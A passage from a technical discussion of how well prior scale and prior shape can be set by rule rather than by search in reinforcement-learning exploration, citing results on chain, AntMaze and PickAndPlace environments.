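How much that would hurt performance is less clear. At the lowest temperature, in 100 dimensions, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance depended on the scale but wasn't very sensitive to it within the correct range, and they saw a similar trend in other settings. The scales they tried at that temperature ran from 3 to 300. Knowing roughly the right scale seems to be enough for joint predictions, but not if the estimate could be off by a large factor in either direction.

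The chain results look similar. Total reward on the chain can't exceed 0.99, so a reasonable prior might have a standard deviation of about 1. By the rough calculation above, that means a β of about 8 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 45 on a 60 × 60 grid. The grid search selected 10, which is close to the first figure and within a factor of five of the second. The rule would have given a sensible starting point without any search, though not the best value.

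DEVOTE does the most to set the prior scale by rule instead of by search, because it bounds the prior and rescales the rewards. It used the same bonus weight in every environment and earned the highest return on both AntMaze and PickAndPlace. This is good evidence that experimenters can set the prior scale in advance, at least when the agent can measure the scale of its own rewards.

Knowledge of the problem helped much less in choosing the prior's shape. Reasoning from the number of dimensions would have suggested a long length scale for PickAndPlace, but the shortest did best in the sweep. For exploration, though, the experimenter can run a sweep without rewards or unfamiliar test data by counting how many places the agent has visited. This only requires knowing which coordinates to count, such as position in a maze or the velocity of a running robot, and doing the extra runs. There is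 no such measure for tuning a classifier that will be used on unfamiliar photographs.
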